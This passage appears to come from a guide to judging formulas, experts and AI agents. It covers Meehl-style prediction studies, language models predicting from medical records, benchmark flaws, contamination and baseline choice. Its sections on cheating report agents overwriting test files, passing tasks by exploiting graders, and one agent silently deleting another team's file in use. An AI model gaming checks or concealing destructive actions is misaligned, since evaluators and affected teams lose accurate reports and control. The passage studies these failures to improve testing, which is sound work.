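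In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) explain how to interpret a comparison in which the expert has more information than the formula. The result is clear if the formula still wins, but if the expert wins, nobody can tell whether that came from combining the facts better or from knowing more of them.

### The Goldberg rule

The best-known contest meets both conditions. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, gives each psychiatric patient scores on 11 scales, and clinicians used the pattern to tell psychosis from neurosis. Lewis Goldberg found a rule that does this with five of the scores:

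$$L + Pa + Sc - Hy - Pt$$

The formula adds a patient's scores on *L* (which detects people who present themselves too favourably), *Pa* (paranoia) and *Sc* (schizophrenia), then subtracts the scores on *Hy* (hysteria) and *Pt* (psychasthenia, an old term for obsessive anxiety). A patient with a total of 45 or more counts as psychotic, and one with a lower total counts as neurotic. For example, a patient who scores 50, 70 and 75 on the first three scales and 65 and 80 on the other two has a total of 50 and counts as psychotic.

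The rule agreed with the eventual diagnosis for 70% of 861 patients from seven settings. The 29 judges, who all saw the same scores, averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%. The rule therefore classified about 69 more patients correctly than the average judge. This gain is modest, but using the rule takes only a few seconds of arithmetic and no training.

Goldberg then showed judges the rule's answer for each patient and let them decide whether to use it. Most improved a little, but none did as well as the rule. Dawes and colleagues describe a similar experiment with baseball. The researchers told people, correctly, that in a certain period the candidate whose team finished higher won the Most Valuable Player award 70% of the time, then asked them to pick winners. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less often, and both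 groups were right less often on average than the rule alone.

### How large the advantage is

The Goldberg result comes from one questionnaire, so it may not generalise. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the research on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl's earlier account of the same project suggests that "substantially better" means roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct. The overall pattern held regardless of the judges' experience, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview data.

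A 2006 meta-analysis of 67 studies, drawn from 56 years of research, covered only mental health practitioners. In its most stringent sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The size of the gain depended on what was being predicted, where the data came from, and how much information the practitioners and the statistical methods each had.

The main source on hiring and university admissions is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect linear relation.

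| Outcome | Formula | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The gap for job performance is large, even though the assessors knew the jobs and often had more information than the formula. The other results in the table are less certain. The whole analysis uses 25 samples from 17 studies, and the last figure for judgement comes from only 161 students. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for overfitting, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though judgement didn't do better than the formula on either.

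Experts and formulas perform about equally well close to half the time, so the popular claim that formulas always beat experts is too strong. When they tie, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less, but the saving is smaller if an expert has to supply its inputs anyway.

### Why equal weights do so well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked how good the formula needs to be. He compared regression, which chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes, with three cruder formulas. One uses the weights implied by a judge's past decisions. Another uses random weights, except that each variable must push the prediction in the sensible direction. The crudest puts all the variables on a common scale and weights them equally. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

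| Prediction | Average judge | Copy of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of ellipses in an experiment | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

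Equal weights beat the average judge in every row, and beat regression in three of the four rows that allow the comparison. Two of those three rows use the same 90 students, so they are closer to one result than two. Ninety students were too few to estimate weights for ten variables reliably. Regression clearly beat equal weights on the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and only 11 scores. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before its weights do better than equal ones.

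The formulas did better partly because they were consistent. The formula that copied a judge beat that judge every time, although it was based only on the judge's own habits. An admissions officer may give more weight to grades in the morning and to letters in the afternoon, while the formula uses the same weights all day. The judges' particular weights seem to have added little, since random ones did about as well, but the judges did know whether each variable made the outcome more or less likely.

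The other part is arithmetic. Suppose two people disagree about which of two unrelated variables matters more, and one uses *X* + 2*Y* while the other uses 2*X* + *Y*. Their predictions still correlate at .80. If *X* and *Y* themselves correlate at .5, as test scores and grades might, the figure rises to .93, so the different weights produce much the same ranking.

Overlap between variables also explains why a few of them usually carry most of the signal. For *m* variables on a common scale, with an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another and correlations of $r_1$ to $r_m$ with the outcome, their plain sum correlates with the outcome at

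$$\frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m}{\sqrt{m + m(m-1)\,\bar r}}$$

If each variable correlates .3 with the outcome and with every other variable, three variables together correlate .41 with the outcome, four correlate .44, and ten only .49. An expert who studies a thick file may be collecting the same information several times. In a bankruptcy study that Dawes discusses, loan officers using five financial ratios correctly classified 74% of firms as solvent or soon to be bankrupt. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly.

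Equal weighting has limits. It works when a higher value of a variable points toward the same outcome whatever the other variables are. Someone also has to choose the variables. Dawes and a colleague wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". The Goldberg rule, for example, gives equal weight to five scores and ignores the other six.

A formula can also beat the experts and still predict poorly. In a Pennsylvania parole study that Dawes and colleagues describe, the interviewers' ratings had essentially no relation to how parolees behaved over the next year, with a highest correlation of .06. A formula using three facts from the file had a correlation of .22, which explains only about 5% of the variation in behaviour.

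### The case for judgement

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, from years of habit, that a man will go to the cinema this week, and then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, so it would be foolish to follow it in this case.

Everyone in this debate accepts that broken legs, the unusual facts that justify overriding a formula, exist, but they are hard to recognise. If a rule gets 70 of 100 cases right and a judge reverses its answer in 20, the judge improves on the rule only if it was wrong in more than ten of those 20. Twenty cases picked at random would contain about six errors, and reversing all 20 would lower the score from 70 to about 62. Goldberg's judges and the baseball experts evidently saw too many exceptions. Research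 that splits judgements into their components supports this. Kuncel and colleagues report that whatever experts add beyond a linear formula usually has little or no predictive value.

These experiments are a harsh test of the argument, though. Goldberg's judges had only questionnaire scores, so they had little chance of finding a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. The results are good evidence that people override too often when they have no new information. They are much weaker evidence about whether a nurse should override a formula after seeing that the patient has turned grey.

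Judgement may also rest on sound theory. Someone who understands how two drugs interact can predict the effect of a combination that no patient has yet taken, which a table of past outcomes could not do. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted this in 1989, but thought it required a well-confirmed theory and accurate measurements, which psychology seldom has, though parts of medicine and engineering have both.

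The strongest case for experts is that they are good at gathering data. Dawes cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. The doctors coded the features they thought important and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, but a regression on their codings predicted survival. The doctors had identified features that mattered but combined them badly, and the regression needed their codings as inputs.

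Experts did better than formulas in some medical studies, although Grove and Meehl found that such results were not concentrated in any one field. In one study that Dawes and colleagues discuss, a specialist in critical care made better predictions than APACHE-II, a standard score for very ill patients. The specialist had taken a history and examined the patient, so the specialist's predictions and the score were not based on the same data. A later version, APACHE-III, was more accurate than specialists' predictions of this kind.

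The most serious challenge comes from *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015), which covered 31 studies with 46 comparisons between a statistical rule and doctors diagnosing the same patients. In 36 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in nine of those 36 the rule cleared more patients. The rule missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons and fewer in two, but it never both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients than the doctors did.

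Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences come from doctors and rules using different thresholds. In one of their studies, of 8,138 emergency patients with a possible blood clot in the lung, a rule called PERC caught 96% of the clots while doctors caught 71%. But PERC cleared only 24% of patients, while doctors cleared 67%. In another study of 7,940 patients with a possible lung clot, the widely used Wells score and the doctors' own estimates had almost the same sensitivity (68% and 69%) and specificity (72% and 70%).

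Most of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. One common flaw probably favoured the rules, since researchers often applied them afterwards, when they may already have known the diagnosis. The studies' weaknesses are therefore not an easy reason to dismiss the result.

The review's result is still compatible with the earlier research. The doctors had met the patients, and in 33 of the 46 comparisons they also recorded their findings in a structured way. Those findings could include the variables in the rule, and a doctor who has just filled in the checklist may already have most of its benefit. The review also included only external validations, which are a harder test for a formula. A formula's advantage in psychology is therefore weak evidence that one will beat a doctor at the bedside, and neither result can replace a comparison on the cases at hand.

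### Where a language model belongs

A language model that estimates risk from a patient's record doesn't fit neatly into either of Meehl's categories, clinical or actuarial. Under the 1989 definition, a method is actuarial only if it is automatic and based on observed relations between data and outcomes, so a program that imitates a human judge doesn't qualify. Most language models learned largely from what people have written, so one that simply answers a prompt about a patient is closer to the clinical method. Grove and Meehl used a looser definition, which counts any computer program as mechanical if its predictions are exactly reproducible. A language model could meet that definition if its settings made it give the same answer every time.

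Whether a language model is labelled a formula or a judge matters because vendors and critics could both misuse this literature. Seventy years of studies in which formulas beat experts are not evidence for a language model just because it runs on a computer, nor do they show that it shares the faults of human judges. Dawes's copies of judges beat the judges they imitated because the copies were consistent. Testers can easily check whether a language model is consistent by giving it the same case several times, reworded or with the facts in a different order, and seeing whether the answer changes.

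Training a language model on outcomes changes how it is classified. *AI for pRedicting Exacerbations in KIDs with aSthma (AIRE-KIDS)* (2025) turned rows of children's medical data into text and trained three open language models to predict emergency visits and hospital admissions. It also trained two kinds of boosted trees, the method behind the second version of Epic's alert. A language model trained this way has learned from observed results, as a regression does. If it also treats every child's record in the same way, it is actuarial in the 1989 sense, though it has far more weights than a regression.

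### Language models against boosted trees

*Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) directly compared prediction methods on EHRSHOT, a public set of hospital records. The eight outcomes to predict included a long stay, a transfer to intensive care and a first diagnosis of pancreatic cancer within a year.

The simple method counted how often each of 388 groups of diagnoses and drugs appeared in a patient's record, once for the past year and once for everything earlier. Boosted trees or TabPFN, a model already trained on millions of artificial tables, then made predictions from these 776 counts. In the second method, a language model read the record as a list of events and wrote a summary focused on the question. A smaller text model trained on outcomes then made a prediction from the summary. The third method, CLMBR, was a neural network trained on sequences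 of medical codes.

Patients could have several hospital visits, so the researchers scored the methods once on each patient's earliest eligible visit and once on the latest. They excluded readmission from the latest-visit count because it was abnormally rare in those visits. They used both AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flagged cases are real. The table shows how many tasks each method won.

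| | Counts | Language-model pipeline | CLMBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest visit, AUC | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Earliest visit, precision-recall | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Latest visit, AUC | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Latest visit, precision-recall | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The language models won some tasks outright, and the overall lead for counting is thin enough that chance could explain it. A fair coin comes up heads at least five times in eight tosses 36% of the time. A tally of wins also doesn't show how large each win was, and the comparison used each method's best variant for each task.

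The study used small language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion, so the result can't settle how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. The data also favoured the formula, because the records consisted entirely of coded entries, whereas a doctor's free-text notes offer nothing to count until somebody codes them. The study does show that a language model's advantage on data like these can't be assumed, since a method that ignores almost everything about the order of events kept up with it.

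*EHRStruct* (2025) tested larger commercial models on structured records. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 95% or more on three of seven tasks that could be solved from the data in the record. On four tasks that needed medical knowledge, its AUC was only 0.53 to 0.62, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.63. Newer models have since overtaken both. An AUC of 0.62 could mean that the model predicts poorly or that the outcome is hard to predict from those records. Running a formula on the same patients would help to tell which, as the plain regression did for the first version of Epic's sepsis alert.

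Some developers now give the language model only the part of the job that human experts did well. In *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026), language models turn free text into yes-or-no answers and standard categories, and boosted trees combine these into a prediction. The Hodgkin's disease study divided the work in the same way, but doctors did the coding, using biopsies. A hospital could test whether the reading helps by running the same trees without the variables taken from the text, and whether the trees help by asking the language model for the prediction directly.

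## Deciding what counts as success before the test

The studies of experts and formulas could usually take their outcomes from records, such as a student's grades or a patient's eventual diagnosis. An agent more often produces work, such as a changed program or a conversation with a customer, that somebody has to judge. Before the agent starts, whoever runs the test should write down which outcome counts as success, who or what grades it, when the answer must arrive to be useful, and what unit the score counts. Each choice can change the score a lot, as counting predictions instead of patients did for the sepsis alert, so a vendor who chooses after the test can publish whichever figure is higher.

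### Code that works and code that a maintainer would accept

Most coding benchmarks count a patch (a change to a program) as a success if it passes automated tests. A company that employs programmers also expects a patch to be good enough that the program's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would merge it into the existing code.

The nonprofit evaluator METR measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that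 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers graded them than when the tests did.

Maintainers are noisy graders too, since they accepted only 68% of the patches that their own projects had already accepted. Dividing by that 68% assumes that they wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, which nobody has checked. But the gap isn't a result of this assumption, because without the adjustment it grows to 35 points.

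Some rejections were about style, but in others the patch broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, so the gap may have changed.

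Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around what maintainers would merge. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, partly to turn their own standards into written criteria. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, affect the score only if the patch passes every blocker.

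Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between the two models grew from 10 points to 28.

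At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches clear every blocker, and the share is probably higher because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style. We therefore can't conclude that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches.

People can also reasonably disagree about what should be a blocker. One task in the first version asked for a new function to handle all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A company that expects to maintain the program for ten years should agree with the maintainer, though someone who needs the program for an afternoon could fairly call the patch a success.

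### Graders that reward an agent for doing nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up an Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had faulty grading, so a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven had faulty tasks, which an agent could complete without the skill being tested or could not complete even with it.

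One of their examples is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents follow the written rules of an airline or a shop. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent is supposed to look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable, and refuse. The grader then compares the database with what it should contain after a correct refusal. Because a correct refusal doesn't change the database, an agent that never looks up the ticket or answers the customer also passes.

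Tasks like this made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set, and an agent that did nothing got exactly those scores. On the airline tasks, the do-nothing agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Another useless agent replied to every request by printing the whole database. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks, because some tasks only required the reply to contain a certain piece of text.

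Zhu and colleagues found large errors in other benchmarks, and one of them made an agent look worse than it was.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | 100% without completing a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
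| OSWorld (using a computer) | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent on those tasks |

Running an agent that does nothing is one of the easiest checks, yet only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, reported a result for anything similarly trivial. A tester can go further by trying to get wrong solutions past the grader. The writer of each FrontierCode task tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and also writes a correct solution that differs from the official one to check that the criteria accept it. Lu and colleagues then have Devin look for other ways to pass without a correct solution.

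Some faults are easy to repair once found. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in websites. Its grader counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not run it. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5%. Zhu and colleagues corrected this fault and another in the network set-up. Fixing the network fault lowered success rates by 10%.

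Repairing SWE-bench has proved much harder. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of its tasks and kept the 500 that seemed sound, which became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails.

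The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, where faults are likely to be common. Still, those 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had been confident that the share of faulty tasks in the benchmark was between 5% and 10%, but it now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. By then, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, which is possible partly because some tests check too little and accept an incomplete fix. Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score,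 so a tester can't correct for them by simply adding points.

### Answers the agent has already seen

In a test, the agent should have only the information that would be available when its answer is needed. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis alert lost its apparent skill once researchers excluded scores from after doctors had acted. Language models have a similar problem called contamination, where their training data includes the test's questions or answers. Every SWE-bench problem comes from an issue with a public fix, so that fix may be in a model's training data.

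GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers thought almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly call for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later release of the software added a parameter with that name. A programmer working on the issue at the time could not have known about that release.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, changing its approach over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced, word for word, the fix or part of the description for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification code.

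This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks would add about 6 percentage points to a score on 500 tasks, although GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well. Contamination also makes faulty tests more harmful. When a test requires a name that the description leaves out, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over a model that programs better but hasn't memorized it.

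Keeping the tasks private helps, and Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks in FrontierCode. A company can also test an agent on its own unpublished records, preferably ones created after the model's training ended.

### Cheating on the task

Agents can also pass a test by exploiting it while working on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found this in all of its capability tests. A model that exploits a fault in a hard task may appear to have a skill it lacks.

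How often agents cheat depends greatly on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the rate of cheating on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer.

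Faisal describes an agent that had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A grader that checked only the amount of free space would count this as a success.

The rate of cheating doesn't show how much cheating inflates a score, since an agent can cheat and still fail. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured the inflation by checking the record of every run by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating:

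$$41.5\% \times (1 - 0.371) = 26.1\%$$

In 1,000 such runs, 415 would pass, but 154 of those would involve cheating, leaving 261 honest passes. For some models, the published score would have been up to five times the score from honest passes alone. A ranking by pass rate could easily put a model that cheats above a more capable one that doesn't. Counting only honest passes may slightly understate skill, because a model that cheated might have passed without cheating.

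Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Under the strictest of three prompts, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. A tester therefore has to decide before the test what counts as cheating, read the run records, and mark passes obtained by cheating as failures.

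### At least once or every time

An agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday, so testers often run each task several times. They can then report the share of runs that succeeded, the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once, or the share that it solved every time. Researchers call the last two pass@k and pass^k, where *k* is the number of runs. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then

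$$\text{at least once} = 1 - (1 - p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{every time} = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds on 60% of runs has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, because the chance of five failures is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Its chance of succeeding all five times is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either the 99% or the 8%.

The 99% is useful when somebody can easily recognise a good answer. A mathematician with proof-checking software can let the agent try five times and throw away the failures. Without such a check, the user has five answers and no way of knowing which to trust. The 8% matters when the agent has to do the same job repeatedly without supervision, as with a program that prepares a company's payroll. If the agent handles many different cases once each, the 60% is the share it will get right.

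Real runs are not as independent as this calculation assumes. They share a model, a scaffold and a set of instructions, and some tasks are much harder than others. An agent that can't access a file it needs for a task will fail all five runs of that task. The three agents below each succeed on 60% of their runs, with five runs per task.

| How the agent does on different tasks | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
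|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on 60% of runs on every task | 99% | 8% |
| Succeeds on 90% of runs on half the tasks and 30% on the other half | 92% | 30% |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never on the rest | 60% | 60% |

The two figures get closer as the tasks vary more in difficulty for the agent. In an extreme case from τ-bench, the agent that does nothing passes the same 38% of airline tasks on every run, so it scores 38% on both measures however often the tester repeats the test.

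One run can also affect the next if the tester doesn't reset the computer, because the agent may find files left over from an earlier attempt. An outage in an outside service can ruin several runs at once. Zhu and colleagues advise testers to clear everything between tasks and to stop the test if a service fails.

For these reasons, a tester can't reliably work out the at-least-once or every-time rate from an average, and has to run each task several times and count the successes. FrontierCode runs each model five times but reports the average, which a buyer can use to compare models but not to judge how consistent any of them is.

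### A plan for the refund agent

The retailer considering the refund agent has thousands of old requests with the clerks' decisions attached. If it used those decisions as the answer key, and the clerks had got 6% of them wrong, the test could rank a worse agent above a better one. An agent that always applied the refund policy correctly would score 94%, while one that always copied the clerks, including their mistakes, would score 100%.

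The retailer should instead grade against audited decisions. Experienced staff take a random sample of old requests and decide each one again under the written policy, without seeing what the clerk or the agent decided. Having two auditors decide each request independently takes more staff time but shows how often they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of requests, a difference of 2 points between two agents may come from the auditors' inconsistency rather than the agents' performance.

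The agent should see only what the retailer knew when the request arrived. A clerk's note such as "refund agreed by phone" reveals the decision, and no such note will exist for a new request. The retailer should remove these notes, along with payment records and later messages from the customer. Some notes also contain facts the clerk had to ask for, such as whether the parcel arrived damaged. Even a good agent may be unable to decide without those facts, so the plan should let it ask for more information in those cases and specify how the auditors will grade that answer.

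If the grader checks only whether money was paid out, the test will have the same flaw as τ-bench. At this retailer 15% of requests should be refused, so an agent that did nothing would score 15%. The plan should require a recorded decision and a reply to the customer within the time the retailer promises. Missing that deadline, or closing a difficult request by marking it as a duplicate, should count as a failure.

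Each customer normally gets one decision, so the main score should be the share of requests the agent decides correctly on a single run. The retailer should also run a few hundred of these requests five times each, because the main score doesn't measure how often the agent changes its decision on the same request. If it approves a request three times and refuses it twice, whether that customer gets the money depends on luck.

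## Choosing the baselines the agent must beat

The retailer can now grade refund decisions, but it still needs other methods' scores on the same requests. Approving everything is right 85% of the time. An experienced clerk might suggest approving a refund only if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery and the item wasn't a final sale. Suppose this rule is right on 91% of the audited requests. The vendor's advertised 92% is only one point higher, and it comes from other companies' requests, so the agent could easily do worse than the rule here.

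### Eight candidates, from cheapest to dearest

| Baseline | At the retailer | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, or always giving the commonest answer | Approve every request | The agent has some skill on these cases |
| A rule with one variable | Approve if the request comes within 30 days | The agent gets something from the other facts |
| A regression or short script | The two-condition rule | Simple software isn't enough |
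| One call to a language model | The policy and the request in a single prompt | Working in several steps with tools helps |
| Several calls and a vote | The same prompt five times | The gain doesn't come only from extra attempts |
| A minimal agent | The same model with order records and a plain loop | The elaborate scaffold helps |
| The process now in use | The clerks' past decisions, graded by the auditors | Switching would improve decisions |
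| A skilled person with the same time and tools | An unhurried senior clerk who sees the same records | The agent is better than a capable person, not just an overworked one |

The order is only a rough guide to cost, and a more expensive baseline is not always harder to beat. If a retailer's clerks are badly trained, the two-condition rule might outperform them.

Voting is on the list because an agent usually calls its model many times on each case, and extra attempts can help without any clever scaffold. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, and its answers are independent, then the majority of three answers is right with probability

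$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.6, voting gives the right answer about 65% of the time, but at *p* = 0.4 it does so only 35% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the model tends to get right and hurts on the others. It also requires answers that can match, and two programs that fix the same bug will rarely be identical. A tester would have to choose between them another way, such as by running each against a set of tests.

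For software tasks, testers can use a ready-made minimal agent such as mini-SWE-agent. *RACE-Bench* (2026) tests it and other agents on adding features to existing programs.

The comparison with a skilled person is the most expensive and the easiest to get wrong. If clerks have two minutes per request and can't see the courier's tracking data, an agent that can see that data may win because of it. Giving the clerks the data might then be cheaper than buying the agent.

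### Picking three or four

Few testers have the resources to run all eight baselines, and most don't need them. Every test should include the baseline that always gives the most common answer, because it takes almost no work to score. A buyer should add the process now in use and the best simple method that someone can build in a day or two. If the agent has an elaborate scaffold, the fourth baseline should be a single call to the same model, or a minimal agent built on it. Testing a skilled person as well is worth the expense if nobody does the job now, or if the vendor says the agent can replace an expert.

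The choice of baselines changes when the agent produces something more complicated than a yes or no. A regression can't write a patch for a program, and there is no most common patch to submit every time. A test of a coding agent could instead compare it with an agent that does nothing, a single call to a language model, a minimal agent and a human programmer.

The tester should write down the list of baselines before seeing the agent's score, and should develop any rule on requests that are not in the test. Trying twenty rules on the test requests and keeping the best one makes the baseline look too strong, for the same reason that a formula looks too good on the sample used to build it.

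All the methods must also handle the same cases, because a small difference in scores can easily be due to chance. Suppose the agent matches its advertised 92% at the retailer, getting 920 of 1,000 requests right while the rule gets 910. The comparison depends only on the requests that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If only the agent is right on 50 of these and only the rule is right on 40, the agent's lead is weak evidence that it is better, since a fair coin tossed 90 times comes up heads at least 50 times in about one run out of six. With 10,000 requests and the same proportions, 500 to 400, the lead would almost certainly not be due to chance.

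### Early warning scores in seven hospitals

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives hospitals a simple baseline for spotting ward patients who are getting worse. It assigns points for abnormal vital signs such as breathing rate, oxygen level and blood pressure, and a nurse can add them up by hand. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with five other scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Two of the others, NEWS2 and the older MEWS, are also simple point scores. The other three are commercial AI tools: the Rothman Index, Epic's Deterioration Index and eCART, which uses boosted trees.

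The outcome was death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, and 16,693 patients (4.6%) had such an event during their stay. To compare alerts fairly, the researchers used a NEWS score of 5, a standard trigger for moderate risk, and set every other threshold to match its sensitivity as closely as possible. They calculated sensitivity across individual scores, but the last two columns count patients over their whole stay at those thresholds.

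| Score | AUC | Patients flagged | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 107,208 | 13,719 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

Epic's index did worse than NEWS, the hand-calculated score. It flagged 6,170 more patients and caught 370 fewer deteriorations. eCART clearly beat NEWS, because it caught only 66 fewer deteriorations while flagging 41,540 fewer patients. A hospital that chose NEWS over eCART would have to respond to about 630 extra alerts for each additional deterioration it caught. At a higher threshold, matched to a NEWS score of 7, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART, eight for NEWS and one for Epic's index.

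*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* discloses that two of its authors have a financial interest in eCART. Dana Edelson has equity in AgileMD, the company that obtained US clearance for eCART, and Edelson and Matthew Churpek both hold patents on it that pay royalties. They stood to gain from a good result for eCART and from a bad one for Epic's competing product.

eCART's advantage over NEWS is probably real, although much of the evidence comes from the same team. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained the model on patients from Illinois and tested it at 21 hospitals in four other states. It had an AUC of 0.834 against 0.766 for NEWS on past records, and 0.828 against 0.767 on new patients. An earlier version of eCART, based on logistic regression, scored only 0.768 on the new patients, about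 the same as NEWS. The newer version uses boosted trees, more recent data and trends such as the highest breathing rate of the past day, and the study didn't separate their effects.

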